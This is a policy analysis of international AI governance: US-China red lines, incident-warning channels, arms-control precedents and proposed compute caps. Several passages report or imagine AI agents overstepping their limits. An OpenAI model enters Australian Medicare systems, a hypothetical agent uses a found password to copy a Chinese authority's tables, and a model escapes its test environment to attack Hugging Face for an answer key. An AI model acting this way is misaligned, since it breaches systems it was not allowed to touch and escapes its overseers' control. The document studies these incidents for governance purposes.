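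Governments had published neither by early December 2026. In the months before the Geneva dialogue, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reported contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. It also noted that France had made AI safety a priority of its presidency of the G7 group of large economies, but it reported no red line that governments had adopted in response. Its list of leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails is generous, since it includes US Vice-President JD Vance, whose government rejects international control of AI, and Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch.

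The campaign also overstates how much the United States and China have already agreed. It describes a ban on giving AI nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" as a principle both have accepted, but their 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes warning systems and communications, where both countries might want to use AI extensively.

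### Drafting duties from the military principle

Suppose that negotiators had to turn the Shenzhen understanding into duties before the next summit. They might define a major attack as the launch of any missile with a range above 500 kilometres, or of more than twenty armed drones at once, and then draft the following (all the numbers are illustrative):

1. By 1 July 2027, each state publishes an order that forbids its forces to launch a major attack without the approval of an officer of a stated rank.
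2. From 1 January 2028, an officer signs an entry in a secure log before every major attack, and the state shows that entry to the other side if a strike is in dispute.
3. From 1 January 2028, neither state sends an armed uncrewed vessel within ten nautical miles of the other's crewed warships.

Anyone could check the first duty by reading the order. It would also be easy to meet, at least for the United States, which has had a public directive since 2012 that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. But an outsider could not see whether commanders obeyed the order. The order might still help a little, because soldiers who know the rule can recognise a breach, and some may eventually report it.

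For the second duty, the other side can detect many missile launches by satellite and radar, so it would know that a log entry should exist. But a state could write the entry afterwards. Cryptography can partly prevent this. Each evening, the state would add random characters to that day's log and run the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. It would give its rival only the string. The rival could learn nothing useful about the log from the string, but changing a single letter of the file would produce a different one. After a disputed strike, the state would hand over that day's file, perhaps to a neutral expert who could keep the other entries secret, and the recipient would repeat the calculation. A match would prove that nobody had altered the log since that evening. It would not prove that the entry was true when written,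 or that the officer had considered the decision before signing. A state could even have software sign in the officer's name.

Checking compliance with the third duty requires no access. A ship's crew can measure the distance to another vessel by radar and share the recording. It may be hard to tell at ten miles whether a vessel is crewed or armed, but negotiators could address this by listing vessel types. The duty would also keep out vessels that a human operator controls by radio, which the principle allows, and it would not cover missiles.

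In this example, the duties that outsiders can observe best are the ones furthest from the original concern. Outsiders can observe distance and publication but not human judgement, so a checkable agreement would have to limit observable things that are only loosely related to human judgement. Negotiators might reasonably begin with the third duty, since a collision or mistaken attack at sea could plausibly start a crisis and neither side would have to open its command systems to inspection.

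### Two weapons bans

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons impose similar bans, and comparing them shows how much the evidence available for checking compliance matters. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban is legally binding and broad enough to cover organisms nobody had thought of in the 1970s. But the convention does not list agents, set permitted quantities or provide for inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members can veto action.

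The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Governments then spent years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets. Both objections are likely to come up again over AI laboratories.

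The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines a weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical is banned unless a state has it for a permitted use and in a suitable amount. The convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, each with its own rules. Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous chemicals, of which a state may hold at most one tonne for purposes such as medicine and protection. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them a year, and international inspectors can visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

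Governments use the lists to determine what to declare, and inspectors use them to determine where to look. The broad ban also applies to substances that are on no list. It already covered the unlisted nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, although the parties did not agree to add that agent's chemical family to Schedule 1 until November 2019.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that the treaty's inspection body has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. That record covers only what states declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but the inspection body's investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. Declarations and inspections did not prevent that violation, but they gave investigators a baseline and a mandate that nobody had at Sverdlovsk.

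An AI agreement could borrow this structure by combining a broad ban, such as the one on self-replication, with a list of models that states must declare, defined by training compute or test results. The analogy weakens over time because developers can give an existing model new abilities through fine-tuning or better tools, whereas a chemical's formula stays the same. If a list of AI models took twenty months to update, as Schedule 1 did after Salisbury, it would be out of date for most of the time it was in use.

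### Starting vague

Diplomats still have a good reason to begin with principles. States that cannot yet agree on limits may agree to study a problem together, and meeting regularly can make limits possible later. The usual example is the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect it and to cooperate on research, but they set no limit on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three related chemicals called halons. Each industrialised party had to hold its consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and every party had to report the figures each year.

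That protocol settles all six points on the list and came two and a half years after a convention that had settled hardly any of them. Other agreements that started out vague have had less success. The biological weapons treaty still has no inspections after half a century. It also committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, but a treaty took another 21 years. The UN climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set numerical targets for rich countries, but the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it.

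Several things helped in the ozone case. Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it looked for substitutes to sell. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. The Vienna delegates had also passed a resolution calling for talks on a CFC protocol, with a target date of 1987, so there was already a plan to replace the vague text.

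Some of these conditions hold for AI. The supply of advanced chips depends on even fewer companies than the supply of CFCs did. The UN's scientific panel could help governments agree on the risks, and a serious accident might have the same effect as the Antarctic finding. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that the same six concerns, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, came up independently at every one of its workshops. That is mildly encouraging, though the campaign that convened them probably attracted people who shared its worries.

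The differences look more serious. A country that gave up CFCs could buy another refrigerant and did not hand its rivals a military advantage, whereas a country that gives up a powerful AI system may lose an advantage it cannot replace. Cheating on CFCs also left traces in the air, which a secret training run does not. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China from measurements taken outside the country. Finally, the ozone schedule allowed thirteen years between the Vienna Convention and the 50% cut. A limit on AI that took as long would apply to a technology its drafters could hardly have imagined.

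Autonomous weapons are an early test of this sequence within AI. Governments endorsed guiding principles in 2019, and six years later they were still discussing what should follow. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the discussions expanded from Geneva to New York during 2025. That may be progress, but the ozone negotiators had agreed on a protocol by the same stage.

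Lonergan suggests a different standard for the US-China steps of September 2026. They have no means of verification or enforcement, and she does not consider them arms control. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. By that standard, a vague text can succeed if officials use the channel and misread each other less often. But it would be a mistake to expect the text to lead to limits by itself. In September, Washington and Beijing set a date for their next exchange of views, but neither announced a date for drafting a rule.

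The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan, which could include such a date. Trump opposes regulation, so the first rule is unlikely to restrict what American companies may build. A duty to tell the other side about certain incidents would be a much smaller concession for him, and it would give the existing channel a specific use.

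## Duties to warn and to share information

Some obligations would not restrict what developers build. A state could promise to warn others of a serious incident involving its AI systems, to compare methods of testing models, or to announce large training runs in advance. Warnings have progressed the most, because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents.

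Neither government's text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defines an incident. Treasury Secretary Bessent has been slightly more specific. He first proposed a system for incidents that could threaten national security, as *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported, and in November he spoke of "serious" incidents. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarised his plan as a channel through which either nation "can promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models". That wording allows a government to send a warning but does not require it to.

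| Step | Settled in public | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | "Serious" incidents, by the American account | Any definition or scale |
| Who detects it | Nothing | Whether companies must tell their government |
| Who sends the warning | One government to the other | Which office, and who staffs it |
| How soon | "Promptly", by the American account | Any deadline |
| What it contains | Nothing | Everything |
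| What the receiver does | Nothing | Whether it must reply, investigate or hold back |
| How a false alarm is corrected | Nothing | Everything |

The AsiaOne report on the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel, so it is unclear whether it is working yet.

### Designing the channel

A duty officer has to decide whether an event is reportable before anyone knows what caused it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations that predates the September agreement, gives three examples: a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft of a frontier model's weights by non-state actors, and a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. A definition based on effects would be easier to apply than one based on causes. It might cover any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's government or infrastructure networks,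 and any theft of the weights of a model above a stated size. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides should sort incidents into classes, so that they could keep the emergency line for the worst and leave the rest to regular meetings.

The developer or the victim will usually notice an incident first, and the developer's government may know nothing about it. A duty on states to warn each other therefore requires domestic laws that make companies report incidents. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident to national authorities, or two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system, but the deadlines suit a regulator looking for patterns and are much too slow for a crisis line between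 states. Voluntary sharing does not fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks* describes how this industry body circulates information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the forum has no part in mandatory reporting.

China and the United States have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces. According to the recommendations, the existing lines lack speed, technical expertise, agreed protocols and resilience. A desk on each side, staffed day and night and authorised to send a first notice before a minister has approved it, would fix many of these problems. The deadline could be six hours from the moment the developer knew. If the deadline ran only from when the government found out, a government could gain time by not asking the developer.

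The receiver would acknowledge the notice, compare it with its own records and warn the operators of the affected networks. It would be harder to get a government to promise to wait, say, 48 hours while the two desks talk before retaliating or publicly assigning blame. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who argued that the United States and China share neither criteria for sending a notice nor an understanding of how to respond to one. Either could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

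Some warnings will be wrong. The sender would correct a false alarm under its original reference number and explain which evidence had changed. The receiver would then pass the correction to everyone it had alerted and lift any emergency measures. If the agreement penalised honest mistakes, officers would learn to wait until they were certain before sending a warning. The sending and receiving desks should also confirm each notice by voice, since a forged one could start a crisis.

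### An agent in a government system

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia is an American ally, but an American company's agent could do the same to a provincial health authority in China.

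On Monday at 9:00, Beijing time, the agent finds a password in a public file and uses it to copy restricted tables. Administrators soon see an American address working through their files faster than a person could. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant cyber incident, and most other operators four, so Beijing could know by early afternoon. The company finds out on Wednesday, when an engineer reads the agent's logs. That evening the American desk sends a first notice:

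- Reference 001, Wednesday 20:00 Beijing time. Information incomplete; next update within 24 hours.
- An AI agent run by a named company entered the authority's statistics server on Monday between 9:00 and 9:40, during an internal test. No US government agency directed it.
- The agent used one valid account and copied four tables. The company has found no sign that they contained patient records.
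- The company stopped the agent on Wednesday at 15:00 and is preserving its logs.
- The agent connected only from the addresses listed. This incident does not explain access from any other address.

For more than two days, Chinese investigators have had no way to tell whether they are dealing with a test that went wrong or espionage with an AI agent. They may also doubt that the company acted alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study in which Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. American officials make similar assumptions. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation groundless.

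The notice could make things worse. It may look like a cover story because it comes after the Chinese side has found the intrusion. A request for Chinese logs might look like an attempt to learn what the defenders can see. If criminals broke into the same server on Thursday, the assurance that the agent had stopped would seem false.

The notice would be more credible if it included details that the receiver can check. Chinese officials could compare the times, account and addresses with their own records. If the notice also disclosed an intrusion they had missed, they would have some reason to think it candid, though they could still suspect the Americans of admitting a small intrusion to hide a larger one. Proving that the company's logs are authentic is a separate technical problem.

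### The hotline and the nuclear accident convention

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum creating a direct link between Washington and Moscow, with teleprinters at both ends, a cable circuit and a backup radio circuit. Each side had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but the memorandum did not require either side to send any.

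The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the leaders exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards it were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. The hotline could not prevent leaders from lying, however. When Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

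In 1971, eight years after setting up their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow had made no public statement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention requires a party to notify "forthwith" the states that an accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. The party must then supply what it knows about the cause, the amount of radioactive material released, the weather and its protective measures, and update this information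 as events develop. Every party names a contact point that is available at all hours.

The duty has a vague threshold and carries no penalty for failing to report. It applies to a release that crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" to another state. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said they will report those too.

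The convention has a mixed record. Japan informed the IAEA on the day the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, but first rated it 4 on the seven-point international scale and took a month to raise the rating to 7. South Korea also complained that it had no proper warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied having had an accident. The amounts outside Russia were too small to harm anyone, so it is debatable whether the duty applied.

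The arrangement that the United States and China have announced resembles the 1963 hotline more than it resembles either later agreement. It will work only if officials answer when the other side calls. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

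Regular contact might make officials more willing to answer when the other side calls. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. Their model is a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They think such talks last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China suspended the military talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024.

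### Exposed weaknesses and missing reports

A warning can reveal too much to a rival. If a notice explains how an agent escaped its test environment, it also shows the reader how to make another agent escape and which weaknesses the developer's monitoring missed. The sender can reduce this risk by describing the effects but not the method, as in the notice above, and by withholding technical details until the developer has fixed the fault. The nuclear convention similarly lets a state supply some information in confidence. But the receiver needs addresses or other traces to recognise the agent, so the sender always has to reveal some details.

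Governments may also keep quiet out of embarrassment or to protect a leading company. Suppose admitting an incident does a government harm *a*, being caught hiding it does harm *c*, and the other side has a chance *q* of finding out anyway. Reporting is then the better choice if *qc* is greater than *a*. If being caught does five times as much harm as admission, the government should report whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. The chance will often be high enough when the incident involves entry into a foreign network, since the victim has its own logs. An escape that stays inside a laboratory, or a theft of weights, may leave no trace abroad, and I expect poor reporting of such incidents whatever the agreement requires.

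Domestic reporting laws and whistleblower protections would raise *q*, and a rule that a notice is not an admission of legal fault would lower *a*. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up a channel, but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

### Comparing tests and announcing training runs

Brookings suggests starting the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects with three risks: cyberattacks, errors that could damage critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Specialists would compare their test procedures and their "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its failures. They could also discuss how to keep a model inside a secure environment and how to protect open-source models, which users can alter without the developer's knowledge.

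Brookings insists that the United States and China should each adopt a test because they find it useful, whatever the other does, and not as part of a bargain. Other analysts want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would constrain Chinese development and, modestly, American capabilities. The Brookings approach is easier to start, but it gives neither government any assurance that the other applies the tests it describes. Political disputes may also still disrupt it. A former US diplomat writing in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes.

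Some tests are dangerous to share, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one. Officials could exchange the scoring method with harmless sample questions instead. Both countries could then run the same test on an open-source Chinese model. If their scores differed widely, they would know their methods disagreed before either had revealed anything about a secret model.

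A duty to give notice of large training runs would go further, since rivals would learn of the runs in advance. Similar duties already exist. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow must give each other at least 24 hours' notice of a strategic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, though that notice goes to a regulator, not a rival power.

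A notice between states might give the developer's name, the planned start and end dates of the training run, and the expected FLOP to the nearest power of ten. It could omit the location, the data and the algorithms. States would have to send it before the run, because a quarterly report could arrive long after the model was finished. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips working at full speed performs about 10^20 operations a second and would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than twelve days. Real clusters are slower, but they could still finish well within a quarter. The notice would not cover improvements made after training. It would mainly give governments time to ask questions and make an unannounced run evidence of bad faith if anyone discovered it.

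### What one state can show by itself

A government can try to reassure its rivals without any agreement. Patell and Guest consider a future in which other states fear that AI will give the United States overwhelming power, and think about attacking before that happens. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not use such power to threaten another country's survival, though it could keep developing AI.

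Private assurances count for little because an aggressive government could give them as easily as a peaceful one. A public promise is better if breaking it would damage the government that made it. The promise restrains an aggressive government only if that damage is at least as large as what the government would gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to reputation would be enough, because the gain could be enormous, American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant state would have less need of other countries' trust.

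Spending money in advance to prove good intentions works no better. An aggressive government would also pay, since doing so gives it time to reach a dominant position. Once the money is spent, it no longer affects what the government does. Intentions can also change with new officials or with the experience of power.

They suggest several steps that the United States could begin now: writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, consulting Congress before any first strike, and tightening oversight of secret weapons programmes. They think no single step would be enough, but several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, a new rule for AI-derived weapons may suggest that such weapons are coming.

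A more speculative idea is to place many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Losing the chips would be a material loss, unlike losing a reputation. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept this today.

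They are more hopeful about reassurance when rivals are unsure whether AI can bring domination, or whether the United States would achieve it or abuse the power. Modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack, but persuading a rival to limit its own AI would probably take stronger evidence. The strongest guarantee they discuss, that American systems lack the threatening capabilities, might require fairly invasive checks for secret systems, such as tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States.

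## Limits on training and computing power

In the published accounts of their talks, neither the United States nor China has offered to limit how powerful its AI may become. Researchers outside government have drafted such limits. A draft treaty from November 2025 would stop large training runs almost immediately, perhaps for decades. Plan A, a scenario from July 2026, would let AI improve under a shared ceiling until about 2035, then pause development at the level of the best human experts and resume it in 2040.

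### What a limit can measure

One option is to cap the size of each training run, which depends on four quantities:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Chips usually run well below full capacity because they spend time waiting for data. A thousand H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half capacity for 30 days perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who knew the number and type of chips and the dates, but not the share of capacity used, could calculate only a maximum, here about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

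States could cap total compute by limiting either the number of chips a country holds or the number its factories make each year. They could count the chips in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares each chip's speed with that of one H100.

States could also agree to halt development once a model reaches a named capability, such as doing a skilled AI researcher's job unaided. Or they could limit the pace of progress by setting a limit on training compute that rises on a schedule. A limit that started at 10^25 FLOP per run and doubled every year would reach 10^26 in a little over three years.

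| Limit | What inspectors measure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Chips, speed, share of capacity, time | Developers can calculate it before they start | Better algorithms achieve more with the same FLOP |
| Total compute | H100-equivalents held or produced | Inspectors need not know what the chips are doing | It restricts harmless computing too |
| Named capability | Test results | It is closest to what states fear | Results come after training, and states can dispute them |
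| Pace of progress | Yearly change in compute or test scores | Benefits can keep growing | It needs a yardstick that stays reliable for years |

### A draft treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence. They believe developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) before someone builds superintelligence. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so their treaty limits computing power instead.

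They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and a party that trained too large a model could not defend itself by arguing that the model was harmless. The limits are:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without oversight.
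- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a party must report the run in advance, with its code, its training data and an estimate of its FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training.
- For further training of a finished model, the prohibition starts at 10^23 FLOP. All training of models that predate the agreement falls under this lower limit, because many of those models are already on computers around the world.

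The most advanced models already exceeded the cap when Scher and colleagues proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at ten times that level, above which developers have extra duties but training is not banned. Either government could also use the inspectors' veto to hold up the other's harmless medium-sized projects and gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

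The draft also requires parties to register clusters. Any set of chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would be covered if they were in one building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Each party has 120 days to submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and must update it at least every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips, though some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely.

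The formula shows why Scher and colleagues chose 16. They assume 8-bit numbers and half of capacity, so the cluster performs

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate, an unregistered cluster could exceed the range allowed without supervision after a week, but it would need about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the main cap of 10^24 FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, reaching the cap would take four years.

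The same calculation shows a gap. The cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so its owner could download a powerful open model and carry out a prohibited amount of further training in that time. Scher and colleagues suggest that the register might have to start at eight H100-equivalents. That would only lengthen the time needed to about five months, and small clusters are harder to find. The definition of a training run also doesn't specify whether several shorter rounds of further training on one model count together.

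Large data centres pose the opposite problem. On the same assumptions, a facility with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. A developer could hardly use so many chips efficiently for such a small run, but even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, it would take little more than a day. An inspector who visited once a month could miss the entire run, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring of declared facilities.

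Companies could still run existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in monitored facilities. The coalition's technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it judged safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Factories could keep making chips under supervision, though the United States and China, initially the only members of the governing council, could jointly cap yearly output to prevent stockpiling. The draft also restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence, and keeps the limits in place until the parties judge that development has become safe.

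### Plan A's moving ceiling

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out Plan A as a year-by-year story in *AI 2040*. The group offers the story as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the story, describes its stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives some of the numbers.

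- In 2029, after a presidential election dominated by AI, the United States and China make a deal. They prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly build better successors. Each side can audit the other's data centres, and developers publish their research methods.
- In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling. Both countries raise it at the same time and the same rate, and people everywhere can use the results.
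- Around 2035, development pauses at "top-expert-dominating AI", which can do what the best human experts do but faster and more cheaply. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment in guarded data centres.
- In 2040, development restarts and leads to superintelligence. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue. Alexander would accept a delay until 2100 if the AI systems themselves advised it.

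Under the plan, countries also slow economic growth to one doubling a year, which is still far faster than normal. They do this through a cap-and-trade scheme for compute, in which governments fix the total and holders trade their shares. Output grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Alexander gives several reasons not to pause earlier and for longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades. A state might have hidden some chips, 1.5% of the total in his account, and a secret project could use them to reach a decisive advantage in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model and no inspection system is adequate.

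These are serious objections to the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which could last much longer than Plan A's pause. Before Plan A came out, Scher and colleagues had already argued against relying on AI systems to solve alignment, because early systems may be unable to do the work or may not be trustworthy, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about Plan A in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He expects people who work on alignment with AI systems to settle on wrong answers and press ahead, though he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

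The choice between the proposals therefore depends on which is more likely, a long halt collapsing or expert-level AI misleading the people who rely on it. Neither side has much direct evidence. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, and the project estimates a 5–20% chance that the plan, or something like it, will happen.

### What each proposal would permit

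| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training stronger general models | Prohibited above 10^24 FLOP from the start | Permitted under a rising ceiling until about 2035, then paused until 2040 |
| Using existing models | Permitted in monitored facilities | Permitted, with stronger models added over time |
| Specialised models | Exemptions possible, even above the cap | Permitted within the shared rules |
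| Making more chips | Permitted under supervision, with a possible yearly cap | Permitted on a very large scale, with growth limits |
| AI research | Restricted where it leads towards superintelligence | Public, with a ban on rapid automated research |
| Duration | Until development is safe, possibly decades | About eleven years, with a possible extension |

A developer of ordinary business software could accept either proposal, but only Plan A would let a company train a better general model in the first year.

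Plan A is much looser on hardware. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the chips that accumulate during the slowdown as fuel for a faster race if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo agrees and says the parties might restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He proposes ensuring that the two governments can destroy the chips built after the deal. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a milder version of the problem because it leaves existing chips in place. They acknowledge that a country could therefore break out quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties had dismantled their chips and factories.

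### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

A fixed FLOP cap becomes weaker as researchers learn to get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, after two years a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP does today. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a run at the cap today, yet it would need no approval and sixteen H100s could finish it in a week.

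The parties could lower the cap each year to compensate. But they would also have to lower the size limit for unregistered clusters, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two after two years. A few good gaming computers have close to that much computing power, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor consumer machines. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven in one step. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change needs the council's agreement.

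It is less clear how fast algorithms would improve under a cap. In the public discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant thought that researchers would probably find a method that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to experiments that need large amounts of compute. If so, a cap on training would also slow algorithmic progress. A third suggested a variant of Plan A that would restrict the supply of chips instead of holding back algorithms, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. These informed opinions are untested because no country has ever capped its training runs.

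A training cap also does not cover improvements that involve no training. The draft covers every method that changes a model's weights, but it excludes better instructions to the model and would not count the extra compute a model uses to reason for longer about a question. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through such use. That judgement soon became outdated, because by the time of the 80,000 Hours interview in July 2026, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment to attack Hugging Face in search of an answer key. An agreement that left all existing models in use would now permit far more than it would have in 2025, unless it also limited what people do with them.

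### Disputes over tests and numbers

Better algorithms don't undermine a capability limit, because it applies however little compute a model needed. But a model can be tested only once it exists. Scher and colleagues think this rules out relying on capability limits for the most dangerous systems, because the parties would have to control the use of a model that should never have been built.

"Top human expert" is also hard to define. A model may write better proofs than any mathematician and still manage a long project badly. Negotiators would have to decide whether a model must match experts in every field or only in those that matter for AI research, and how much human help the experts may have. A government that wanted to continue would choose a test its models still failed, or give the examiners a weakened model.

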